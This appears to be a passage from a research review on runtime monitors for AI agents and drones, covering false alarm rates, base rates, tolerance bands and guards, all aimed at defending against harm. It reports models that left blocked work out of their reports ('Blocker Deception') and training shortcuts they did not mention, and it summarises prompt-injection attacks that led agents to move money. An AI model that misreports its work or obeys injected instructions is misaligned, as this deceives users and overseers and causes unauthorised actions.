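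OpenAI found a similar weakness in what models report about their work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

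Omissions can mislead users, whatever the reason for them. If a user isn't told that the agent couldn't open one of the files, they will rely too much on an analysis that looks finished. A monitor has a reasonable chance of detecting this omission, because the failed attempt to open the file should appear in the trace, and the monitor can check whether the final report mentions it. Shortcuts are harder to detect this way, since they may look like ordinary work unless the monitor also has the task's requirements.

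### Why declarations are inaccurate

Some inaccurate declarations were once correct. They became inaccurate when a developer changed the code without updating the description, or when a dependency changed. Skills are especially exposed to dependency changes, because 2,830 of the 2,871 skills that depend on other software left at least one dependency without a fixed version. Such a skill can start to behave differently even though nobody has edited it. A digital fingerprint of the skill's own files would not reveal the change, so the author would also have to fix the versions of the dependencies.

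In other cases, the format doesn't let skill authors declare what they need to. Pandey and colleagues found evidence of access to passwords or other credentials in 13% of skills, but the "allowed-tools" line has no way to express it. They left credentials out of their comparison because every skill that used them would otherwise have counted as under-declared. Developers have proposed new fields for the skill format, but these would help only if skill authors filled them in accurately.

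Careless writing probably explains many of the faults in MCP descriptions. If a developer supplies no description, the standard Python toolkit uses the explanatory comment at the top of the function, and if that is missing too, the tool has no description. Inconsistent tools on the same server also often share the same type of fault. On servers with several such tools, 66% of them had the server's most common type, which Shi and colleagues attribute to shared habits and templates. One tool in their collection has a description about local weather forecasts but code that looks up exchange rates, most likely because somebody copied the text from another tool. An automatic check before publication could catch mistakes like this with little effort.

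Deliberate deceit is the hardest cause to measure because a lie and an oversight can produce the same mismatch. The tool that adds a secret key to its reply might be an attack, or a developer might have forgotten to remove a line used for testing. Shi and colleagues do not estimate how many of their cases were intentional. The scanner rated 5.4% of the skills as malicious or suspicious, while 78% of the skills that listed tools had a list that did not match their contents, so most of those mismatches are probably innocent.

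The unmentioned shortcuts in Google's training run don't fit neatly under any of these causes. No text had gone out of date, and the model had the vocabulary it needed. The omissions would be deceit only if the model was trying to mislead someone, and the percentages can't show whether it was. The percentages do suggest that the training process produced the omissions, so in this case the developer who designs the training is the one who can fix the problem.

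## Why do well-behaved agents get flagged?

A monitor that reports every deviation will eventually report an agent that has done nothing wrong. Buhnova warns that an agent can be flagged for a slight deviation that reflects only the accuracy of its declaration. Suppose the twin that Drone 2 sends to Drone 1 leaves out the effect of wind, and a gust pushes Drone 2 half a metre off its predicted path. The monitor correctly reports that the drone left the path, but the authority then makes a mistake by lowering Drone 2's reputation.

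The surveys of MCP tools and agent skills found that inaccurate declarations are common, but harmless deviations have other causes too. In 2019 Cioroaica and colleagues listed five challenges in monitoring downloaded vehicle software: unfamiliar hardware, third-party components, changing environmental conditions, a changing operational context, and software that keeps learning. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a monitoring design for AI agents and adds causes that lie in the monitoring itself, such as records that arrive late. Both lists come from reasoning about how such systems work, so they don't show how common each cause is.

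### Learning and randomness

An agent that learns can stop matching its declaration. For example, a drone might learn to save battery power by taking wider turns than its digital twin predicts. In their 2022 paper on collaborating robots, Cioroaica and colleagues noted that engineers had no solution yet for distinguishing such occasional adaptations from occasional failures planted by an attacker.

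AI agents' behaviour varies even when they aren't learning, because language models choose their words partly at random. Yagubyan (2026) measured this variation in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* by having six models attempt each of 19 tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models.

Pairs of runs on the same task were fairly similar in which tools the agent called and in what order, with an average score of 0.87 out of 1. The arguments it passed to those tools were less consistent, at 0.69. Vague requests lowered that figure to 0.52. The final replies matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases.

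Differences in tool arguments had no clear link to success. One run might look up "Alice" and another "alice", with the same result. But when a model's tool sequences for a task were more consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less consistent. An unusual sequence is therefore some evidence of trouble. Most runs in the less consistent group still succeeded, though, so a monitor that treated every change of sequence as a breach would probably flag many good runs. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

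### New hardware and surroundings

New hardware can change an agent's behaviour as well as its speed. Suppose a drone's maker moves the control software to a slower computer. Position readings now reach the software later, so the drone starts each turn later and flies a slightly different path, even though its code is the same. Third-party components can have a similar effect if the maker never tested the software with them.

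An agent may also work in conditions that its declaration doesn't cover. If a drone's maker built its twin from flights over farmland, the drone may slow down between tall buildings, where the wind is less predictable. The 2019 architecture partly allows for this by recording the state of the vehicle and its surroundings before running the twin, but conditions can change between the simulation and the real manoeuvre.

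AI agents that manage computer systems face the same difficulty. An agent may read a setting and plan an action, and somebody may then change the setting before the agent acts. A guard could block every action based on out-of-date information, but the change may have nothing to do with the action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) measures how often such guards block harmless actions, using paired scenarios to separate changes that invalidate an action from changes that don't.

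### Declarations that are too simple or out of date

A digital twin is deliberately simpler than the agent. In the 2019 architecture, the simulation has to run faster than real time, so its models must be abstract enough to run quickly while staying accurate enough to be useful.

A twin that simplifies the real software can cause false alarms if it predicts a single path, because any detail the maker left out can produce a deviation. For example, a twin might model turns as instantaneous when the real drone needs a second to bank. The monitor would then detect a deviation at every turn, and a trustor could easily mistake these regular deviations for persistent misconduct. If the twin instead gives a range of acceptable outputs, the real software can be much more complicated than the twin and still comply, as long as it stays within the range.

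An outdated declaration can also get a well-behaved agent flagged. If a developer adds a feature and forgets to update the description, the monitor will flag the feature whenever the agent uses it. Brömme calls this a valid finding against an incomplete baseline.

A monitor can flag a well-behaved agent if it judges past behaviour by a new rule. Suppose a company decides at noon that agents need approval for all payments. An agent that paid a bill at eleven did nothing wrong, but a monitor that checks the morning's trace against the new rule will flag it. Brömme's design therefore ties each finding to the version of the rules in force when the agent acted. If a run is already in progress when the rules change, someone has to decide which version applies.

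### Missing and late records

Gaps in a trace can look like gaps in behaviour. If the approval system's log fails for an hour, the trace will contain payments without approvals, even if a manager approved every one. Brömme argues that a missing record does not prove that an event never happened, and sorts required events into four states:

| State | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Observed | A valid record matches the requirement |
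| Unobserved | No record matches, although the necessary recording was working |
| Violated | Reliable records establish that the agent broke the requirement |
| Unknown | The recording had gaps, or the records are unclear or in conflict |

Because the log failed, the approvals would be "unknown". Even an "unobserved" approval could have an innocent explanation, since the manager might have approved the payment by phone.

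Late records cause temporary false alarms. If the approval reaches the monitor a minute after the payment, the monitor may report a missing approval and then have to revise the finding. Mismatched clocks can also cause false alarms. If the approval system's clock is two seconds fast, an approval given just before a payment will appear to come after it.

Delegation can also cause a well-behaved agent to be flagged. An agent might pass a payment to a second agent, which obtains the approval under its own name. A monitor that looks for an approval under the first agent's name won't find one.

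Sometimes the records contradict each other. In one of Brömme's examples, an agent reports that a tool call failed, but a gateway recorded sending the call and the outside system recorded receiving it. The agent may be lying, or it may have reported honestly after the reply got lost. Brömme's design records a conflict in such cases but does not treat the conflict alone as a violation. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how many false alarms these distinctions would prevent.

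### Five safety rules applied to recorded runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* measured how often a monitor flags harmless runs. The study applied five rules to recorded runs, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data to others
- changing a setting or operating a device

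In temporal logic, the rule on deletion is:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a))

Every destructive action must be approved before it happens or at the same point in the run. A program sorted the agents' tools into the five classes by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tools' names.

These are general safety rules, not the agents' own declarations. The results therefore don't measure how often agents depart from what they declared.

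The main test used AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o without defences. Attackers had hidden instructions in 6,680 of these runs and succeeded in 1,931. The monitor flagged 1,354 of the successful attacks, or 70.1%. It also flagged 36 of the 123 runs without an attack, a false alarm rate of 29.3%. With so few benign runs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%.

| Area | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
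|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All four | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The problem also occurred with models other than GPT-4o. Across 22 models, the false alarm rate ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%, and the share of successful attacks that were flagged ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%.

The same rules flagged 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%) in STAC, a collection of attacks that build up harm through a chain of calls that each look innocent. The other 136 chains ended in actions outside the five classes, such as calendar changes. STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. A third collection, R-Judge, includes safe runs, and the rules flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones. Many of the unsafe records involved harmful text, such as bad advice, which rules about actions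 can't detect.

#### Why the rules flagged so much ordinary work

The rules were meant to separate approved actions from unapproved ones, but the AgentDojo traces contain no approvals. In each run, the user sends one message at the start, and the agent then works alone, with no chance for the user to approve a proposed action. None of the 68 tools prompts for approval either, so each rule flagged every action of its risky type. This explains the banking results, where the attacker's goal and the user's request both involve moving money. As acknowledged in the study, a simple keyword list would have produced the same verdicts.

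The traces also lack timestamps, so the researchers could not use them to test time-based rules, such as accepting consent only if it is less than 24 hours old. They could demonstrate such rules only on logs they had written themselves.

The same rules could clear an approved action if the record included the user's approval. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, agents have to ask users for confirmation before changing anything. The study found explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so the study couldn't measure detection there.

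Some early false alarms came from misclassified tools. For example, get_most_recent_transactions was classed as a tool that moves money because its name contains "transaction", although it only displays past payments. After the researchers excluded tools that only read data, the false alarm rate fell from 32.5% to 29.3%, while detection barely changed.

#### What provenance added

The traces contained some useful history, including where the agent found a payee or an email address. The study used this *provenance* to write narrower rules. For example, a banking agent might read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money in each of two runs. In one, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the other, it goes to an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. A rule against all unapproved transfers flags both runs, but a rule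 against transfers to unknown payees flags only the attack.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any unapproved transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: any unapproved sending or sharing | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule nearly halved false alarms in banking but also moderately reduced detection. The GPT-4o figures come from only 25 benign banking runs and 46 benign office runs, but the payee rule reduced false alarms for 20 of the 22 models. It could not have increased them, because it flags a subset of what the broader rule flags. It would still flag a user's legitimate first payment to a new payee, such as a plumber.

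The gain was smaller when the researchers used both provenance rules with the rest of the original set. The false alarm rate across all four areas fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because other rules still flagged many of the same runs. The study also found that an attacker who can plant text in the trace can fool a simple provenance rule, although a stricter version resisted the attacks tested.

The researchers never reran the tasks with the monitor blocking actions, so the false alarm rate is only a rough guide to how much useful work the rules would stop. They consider the five general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

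### Why most flags can be wrong

A false alarm rate of 29.3% does not mean that 29.3% of flags are wrong. The share of wrong flags also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose there are 10,000 runs, attackers target 100 of them, and every attack succeeds. At the rates from the AgentDojo test, the results would be:

| | Attacked runs | Benign runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 2,901 | 2,971 |
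| Not flagged | 30 | 6,999 | 7,029 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of the 2,971 flags (2.4%) would be correct. Even if the false alarm rate were 22.0%, the lowest value in the confidence interval, 3.1% of flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7% with no drop in the detection rate.

The example assumes that every attack succeeds, which matters because the 70.1% detection rate applies only to successful attacks. In the recorded runs, most attacks failed, and the monitor flagged 34.3% of all attacked runs. At that rate, only 34 of the flags in the example (1.2%) would fall on attacked runs.

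Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that search computer logs for intruders. The *base rate* is how common intrusions are in the first place, and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging an alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is genuine is:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(¬I) × P(A | ¬I)]

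Here I means that an intrusion took place, ¬I that none did, and A that the alarm went off. When intrusions are rare, P(¬I) is close to 1, so most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate, P(A | ¬I), is small.

Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only one record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. If a detector caught all of these and falsely flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it falsely flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson assumed the record and intrusion counts, but the conclusion holds for any similarly rare event.

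Axelsson also expected security staff to learn to ignore all alarms if most were false, even when there were few enough to investigate. Burglars have long exploited the same weakness by defeating alarm systems in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent similarly stop paying close attention after many requests for approval.

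A more accurate monitor can make each alert much more likely to be correct. *StepShield* (2026) tested several monitors on a set of runs in which 8.1% of the agents had gone rogue. The StaticGuard monitor caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the others, so 91% of its alerts were wrong. A language-model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the others, so about 40% of its alerts were wrong. *StepShield* calls the 8.1% rate realistic, but it would be very high for many uses. If only 1% of runs were rogue, about 85% of the judge's alerts would be wrong.

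Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, counted the false alarms from three other monitors. In four tests, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs (239 of 510 overall). They attribute this partly to designers who would rather flag borderline cases than miss unsafe behaviour. These figures come from safety benchmarks, where unsafe runs are probably more common than in ordinary use, so the share of false alarms could well be higher in practice.

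### How small errors add up over a long run

The AgentDojo false alarm rate applies to whole runs, but many monitors give a verdict after every step. If each step by a well-behaved agent has a probability p of causing a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 0.1% chance per step, a run of 200 steps has about an 18% chance of a false alarm.

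| Chance of a false alarm per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | More than 99.9% |

To keep the chance at 1% for a run of 200 steps, the monitor could make only about one false alarm in 20,000 steps.

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent act without asking for approval each time. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the mode's checks had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic and missed 17% of real actions in which the agent had overstepped. If the 0.4% applied independently to each action, a well-behaved agent would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 actions.

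Some monitors instead estimate after each step how likely the agent is to succeed. These estimates can be well calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of runs with a score of 0.8 succeed. But *E-valuator* (2025) points out that good calibration at every step doesn't limit how many successful runs the monitor will flag at some step.

In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. An agent might repeat the same harmless but undeclared action ten times in one run and never in the next. For a given average rate per step, this clustering means fewer runs contain a false alarm than the formula predicts. But if the action is part of the agent's normal routine, like the drone's slow turns, the monitor will flag every run.

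## How can a monitor allow for small deviations without missing real breaches?

A monitor that reports only large deviations raises fewer false alarms, but a threshold wide enough to allow for every gust of wind may also allow a dangerous manoeuvre. A monitor can distinguish the two more reliably if it uses information besides the size of the deviation, such as how much noise to expect, which rule the agent broke, or whether the deviation keeps recurring.

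### Tolerance bands

The simplest method is to raise an alarm only when a reading falls outside a band around the predicted value. Suppose the errors in Drone 2's position readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a metre. About 0.27% of readings will be more than 1.5 metres out, so at ten readings a second, a band of 1.5 metres either side would produce a false alarm roughly every 40 seconds. A band of 2.5 metres would produce one about every two days of flight. But if the drone settled half a metre off course, a monitor using the wider band would take nearly an hour, on average, to detect it.

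Averaging makes this trade-off less severe. The average of 25 readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so a steady half-metre error stands out within a few seconds. Averaging helps this much only if the errors are independent, but successive satellite-positioning errors are often similar.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Runtime Monitoring Using Environment-Aware Digital Twins* (Woodcock, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) derives the tolerance from a model of the noise. Its example is a simulated agricultural vehicle that must follow a straight line and stay within 0.1 metres of it on one side. Ten times a second, a controller reads the vehicle's position and direction and sets its steering and speed. Woodcock and colleagues added random errors to all four quantities and ran the simulation 10,000 times. For each run, they recorded how far the vehicle strayed beyond the limit and the longest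 time it stayed there.

A monitor on the real vehicle would then repeat these steps:

1. Calculate a moving average of each sensor and control signal.
2. Calculate each signal's moving standard deviation, which measures the current noise.
3. Compare that noise with the noise in the simulations.
4. If they differ too much, warn the user that the simulations used the wrong assumptions and need repeating.
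5. Measure how far and for how long the vehicle goes beyond its limit.
6. If the results don't match the simulations, warn the user that the vehicle is unsafe.

The fourth step is easy to leave out, but the band depends on it. If a sensor wears out and its readings become noisier, a monitor with a fixed band will start to report the noise as breaches by the vehicle. If the air is calmer than the engineers assumed, the band will be wider than it needs to be and may hide a fault.

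The sixth step allows behaviour to exceed the limit briefly if the simulations predicted it. That may be acceptable at the edge of a farm track, but it would be unsuitable for a drone's declared minimum distance of 40 metres unless the trustor had agreed to occasional lapses.

The method needs measurements of the real noise and enough computing power for thousands of simulations. The study doesn't specify how large a difference in noise should trigger a warning, and it reports no false alarm or detection rates. It does show how an engineer with money for only one upgrade might choose one that narrows the band. In simulation, a better satellite receiver reduced violations more than a better steering motor did.

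### Measuring how far a run departs from the declaration

Tolerance bands suit quantities such as position and speed. For sequences of actions, process mining, a field that compares records of work with models of how the work should proceed, uses a method called *alignment*. It matches the observed steps with the declared ones and counts what is left over. If an agent declares the steps a, b, c, d and the trace contains a, c, d, the best alignment is:

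| Declared | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed** | a | – | c | d |

Each unmatched step costs 1, so this run costs 1. In the worst case nothing would match, and all four declared steps and all three observed steps would count, for a cost of 7. *Fitness* puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

fitness = 1 − cost / worst-case cost = 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86

If the declaration permits several sequences, the program searches for the one closest to the trace, so the agent is not penalised for taking a permitted alternative route. This search can be slow for long runs and for declarations with many branches.

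Equal costs can be badly misleading. Suppose the four steps are to read an invoice, get approval, pay it and file the receipt.

| What the agent does | Cost | Worst case | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never files the receipt (a, b, c) | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Pays without approval (a, c, d) | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Gets approval after paying (a, c, b, d) | 2 | 8 | 0.75 |

A run with an unapproved payment gets the same score as a run with a missing receipt, and a higher score than a run in which the payment was approved late. A monitor that flagged every run scoring below 0.8 would therefore flag the late approval but miss the payment that was never approved.

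Giving the steps different penalties helps. If skipping the approval carries a penalty of 10, the unapproved payment's fitness falls to 0.38, while the missing receipt's rises to 0.94. But any fixed penalty lowers the score less in a long procedure. If the approval were one of 100 steps, a run that skipped it would still score 0.95. Fitness is therefore useful for deciding which runs a person should look at first, but an essential approval needs its own rule, which good behaviour elsewhere can't outweigh.

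### Hard and soft rules

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, divides rules into *hard* and *soft*. Breaking a hard rule even once is a breach, but an agent may briefly break a soft rule if it then recovers. For an AI financial adviser, the hard rules include never revealing personal data or making an unauthorised trade, and the soft rules include keeping a professional tone.

Three numbers set the tolerance. Let H(t) be the share of hard rules that the agent satisfies at step t, and S(t) the share of soft rules. In a session of T steps that starts with its preconditions met, the agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract if:

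- P[H(t) = 1 at every step t] ≥ p
- P[whenever S(t) < 1 − δ, S(t′) ≥ 1 − δ at some step t′ from t to t + k] ≥ p

The recovery step t′ must also come before the session ends. One of Bhardwaj's examples uses p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. In at least 99% of sessions, the agent must then break no hard rules. Separately, in at least 99% of sessions, whenever the agent breaks more than a tenth of the soft rules, it must be back within that limit three steps later.

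The definition lets an agent break soft rules repeatedly. If a contract has ten soft rules and δ is 0.1, an agent can break the same one at every step of every session. It can also break five, recover for one step and break them again. A trustor who cares about a particular soft rule has to give it its own limit or make it a hard rule.

Establishing a high value of p also takes many test sessions. Even if an agent never broke a hard rule, a tester would need about 300 independent sessions to be 95% confident that p was at least 0.99. Bhardwaj's main experiment had 30 sessions per model with a contract, so even a perfect record would show only that p was at least about 0.90, with the same confidence.

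That experiment used seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, as financial advisers. Each model also had 30 sessions without a contract.

| Average across the seven models | With a contract | Without a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules satisfied | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Soft rules satisfied | 82.9% | 98.2% |
| Soft violations per session | 6.15 | 0.10 |

The improvement on hard rules was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. Mistral Large 3 still committed about four hard violations per session with the contract in force.

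Soft violations rose sharply. Bhardwaj argues that the contract only revealed violations that were already there, but the evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. The figures in the right-hand column come from replaying the recorded sessions through the same evaluator with the same rules, so if those sessions had contained six violations each, the evaluator should have found them. Perhaps the contract's wording, which went into the agent's prompt, changed the replies, or perhaps the evaluator had less information about the recorded sessions. A follow-up paper by Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, advises caution about the comparison because the baseline detects almost no soft violations "by construction".

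In another experiment, removing the recovery mechanism did not change the shares of hard and soft rules satisfied or the number of soft violations. A combined reliability score still fell by about 0.2 for all four models tested, but only because it includes a term for recovery. Bhardwaj nevertheless takes the drop as evidence that recovery matters most.

The idea of separating hard and soft rules doesn't depend on these results, but it has practical drawbacks. Checking a contract took under 10 milliseconds per action, excluding the time a separate program needs to turn a reply into something a rule can test, such as a score for tone. By default the software only reports a soft violation, so its user has to write the correction. Contract phrases in the prompt, such as "violated constraints", also triggered the cloud provider's default content filter, which blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions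 until Bhardwaj chose a less restrictive setting.

### Waiting for repeated evidence

A monitor can also hold back until a deviation recurs. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of flagging a well-behaved agent and a 70% chance of flagging a misbehaving one. If the errors are independent, a rule that requires two flags in three checks has a false alarm rate of:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The same formula with 0.70 in place of 0.05 gives a detection rate of about 78%, so the rule catches more breaches than a single check and raises fewer false alarms.

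| Rule | Well-behaved agents flagged | Misbehaving agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 70% |
| At least one flag in three checks | 14% | 97% |
| At least two flags in three checks | 0.7% | 78% |
| Three flags in three checks | 0.01% | 34% |

The two-of-three rule brings a large gain when misconduct is rare. If 1% of agents misbehave, it raises the share of flagged agents that are actually misbehaving from 12% with one check to 52%.

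Allowing for small deviations delays the response to real breaches, because the monitor always lets a misbehaving agent's first deviation pass. This delay is tolerable if the agent answers a question outside its remit, but not if it deletes a database.

#### When the errors repeat too

The two-of-three rule doesn't prevent false alarms caused by a wrong declaration. For example, the drone whose twin leaves out banking time would be flagged on all three of three turns. If the 5% false alarm rate arises because one well-behaved agent in 20 has a faulty declaration, those agents fail every check and the others pass every check, so the rule still flags 5% of well-behaved agents. Similarly, if the monitor misses 30% of misbehaving agents because it can't observe what they do, more checks of the same kind won't find them.

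Several monitors may also make the same mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 6,000 retail and financial tasks to pairs of agents running the same model, with the second agent continuing the first one's work. At least one agent failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90%. If failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of all tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Some of this overlap may be due to the second agent continuing poor work by the first. But failures also coincided strongly in designs where the agents never saw each other's output.

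Replacing the second agent with a different model weakened the association. Using a model from another company did not consistently weaken it further, although the experiment tried only one replacement of each kind. These agents were doing tasks, not monitoring, but language-model judges can share errors too, so three votes from one model probably provide much less evidence than three independent votes. A second check is more informative if it uses a different model, task or source of data.

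#### The Cologne traffic simulation

In *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems*, Müller, Meuser and colleagues (2019) used repeated evidence to detect misbehaviour among vehicles that warn each other about traffic jams. A central broker groups similar reports and treats the largest group as the reference. It classes a vehicle as misbehaving if its report differs from the reference by more than a threshold.

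Müller and colleagues simulated traffic across Cologne, with 10% of the vehicles misbehaving. In one setting, where 10% of the data from honest vehicles was also wrong, each check caught about 45% of misbehaving vehicles and wrongly flagged about 10% of honest ones. Each check alone would be far too unreliable to justify excluding a vehicle.

They then estimated what would happen if the broker excluded a vehicle only after three flags in a batch of three reports, and wiped the slate clean after each batch. After 15 batches, or 45 reports:

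- misbehaving vehicles excluded: 1 − (1 − 0.45³)¹⁵ ≈ 76.1%
- honest vehicles excluded: 1 − (1 − 0.10³)¹⁵ ≈ 1.49%

Müller and colleagues call this a "rough illustrative calculation". The simulation supplied the rates for single reports, and the formula assumes that errors in successive reports are independent. An honest vehicle with a badly adjusted sensor would break that assumption and probably be excluded early. The mechanism also assumes that the broker and most vehicles near any event are honest, although a few trusted hidden observers can make up for a dishonest local majority. Because the mechanism compares vehicles with each other rather than with their declarations, a false belief shared by most of them would become the reference.

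The risk of excluding an honest vehicle also grows over time. The formula puts it at 14% after 450 reports instead of 45. At one report a second, 450 reports would take seven and a half minutes.

#### A limit that holds however long the monitor watches

A method that Bhardwaj and colleagues use to certify reliable systems can stop this risk from growing. To adapt it to flagging, the monitor starts each agent with a score of 1 and multiplies that score by a factor after every check. With the 5% and 70% rates from the earlier example, a deviation multiplies the score by 0.70/0.05 = 14, and a clean check multiplies it by 0.30/0.95 ≈ 0.32. The monitor flags the agent if the score reaches 20.

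In the first three checks, this amounts to the two-of-three rule. One deviation gives a score of at most 14, while two deviations and a clean check give about 62. Unlike that rule, this method keeps the chance of *ever* flagging a well-behaved agent at or below 1/20, however many checks follow. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their certifying version on 8,000 simulated sequences of 500 results each. It issued a false certificate in at most 4.7% of them, below the 5% limit.

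A good record makes the method slow to react. After ten clean checks, an agent could deviate five times in a row without being flagged, and only the sixth would take the score past 20. Restarting the score periodically avoids this, but each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm. The guarantee also requires that a well-behaved agent's chance of deviating at the next check never exceeds 5%, whatever happened before. An agent with a faulty declaration doesn't meet that condition, so the method will flag it too.

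### Flagging only the changes that matter

A monitor does not need to count deviations if it can tell which ones do not affect safety. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, the 2026 study of agents that act on out-of-date information, tested how well different guards can do this. In one example, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and decides to promote it, or put it into use. Before the agent acts, somebody updates an audit field in the same record. The agent's information is now out of date, but the promotion is as safe as before. If the snapshot had failed a new validation instead, the promotion would be unsafe.

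The study compared three guards that check an action at the moment it takes effect. The most selective one tests the conditions that make the action safe:

```
promote the snapshot only if:
    validation = passed
    promoted   = false
    policy     = allowed
    integrity  = ok
```

The researchers ran 16 kinds of operation on a real database and timed each change to fall just before the action.

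| Guard | Blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Attempts that ended safely and successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version | The record the agent read has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Conditions | A safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

In these tests, 45.5% of the attempts without a guard had unsafe effects. All three guards reduced that to zero for the hazards that the conditions covered, but the selective guard let far more legitimate work through than the other two. It added only a fraction of a millisecond of delay.

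The selective guard's weakness is that somebody has to think of every condition. When the researchers added five hazards that the conditions left out, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it, the selective guard let the unsafe action through in every trial. The two cruder guards blocked three of the five, because those hazards happened to change the record. They missed the other two, which involved information stored elsewhere. For actions that are hard to undo, it may make sense to combine the approaches by requiring the conditions to hold and sending unexplained changes to a person.

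Even a correct condition can fail if the guard checks it at the wrong moment. One of the missed hazards was deleting a file just as another job started to depend on it. A new condition required that no job refer to the file. This worked when the reference was already in the database, but when the two operations overlapped, the guard still allowed the deletion in all 100 trials. The researchers had to make each operation wait for the other to finish, which added about 0.2 milliseconds.

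The guard also has to get its facts from the system, not the agent. When the version guard relied on the version number the agent wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions had unsafe effects. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong version number in 43.7% of its requests. When the system kept its own record of what the agent had read, no unsafe actions got through.

The explanation given for a block also affects how often agents attempt the unsafe action again. They did so after 48.2% of blocks when told only that the version had changed and shown a possibly outdated copy of the record, but after only 1.6% when told which condition had failed and its current value. The guard still has to block the repeated attempts in either case.

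A drone monitor could use the same approach to excuse a late arrival at a waypoint if the drone still keeps its distance from other drones. As with the database, this works only if the list of commitments is complete.

### Revising the declaration

If the declaration is wrong, the best remedy is to correct it, but it is hard to establish that the declaration, and not the agent, is at fault.

The pattern of deviations can help distinguish an inaccurate twin from a misbehaving drone. If every drone of one type takes a second longer to bank than its twin predicts, the twin is probably too simple, but if only one drone does, that drone deserves a closer look. A deviation that begins on the day of a software update suggests that nobody updated the twin, although the update could also be malicious.

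A reference based on past behaviour can go out of date even when the agent has not been updated. Agent Behavioral Contracts uses a drift score based partly on how far an agent's recent mix of actions differs from the mix in earlier, compliant sessions. If customers start asking for different things, the mix changes and the score rises, even though the agent still follows all its rules. Bhardwaj acknowledges this risk but offers no automatic way to tell when the reference needs replacing.

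#### Finding the part that is wrong

*A Model-Based Approach for Monitoring and Diagnosing Digital Twin Discrepancies* (Hosseinkhani, Leucker and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to locate the source of a mismatch between a digital twin and the real system. A mismatch can occur because a component breaks, wear gradually changes how the machine behaves, or data fails to arrive. The method first checks whether the real system obeys a set of rules, then uses the twin's structure to work out which parts could explain any violation.

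The example is a tent with three heated zones in a row and four temperature sensors, placed at the ends and between the zones. A rule might require each sensor to show at least 20 °C or a sufficient rise within 42 seconds. The diagnosis assumes that a working component with correct inputs produces a correct output, so if a sensor's reading breaks its rule, something that feeds into it must be faulty. If several readings break their rules, the method looks for the fewest faults that would explain them all. For instance, if the sensors on both sides of the middle zone are too cold, a single broken heater in that zone could be the reason.

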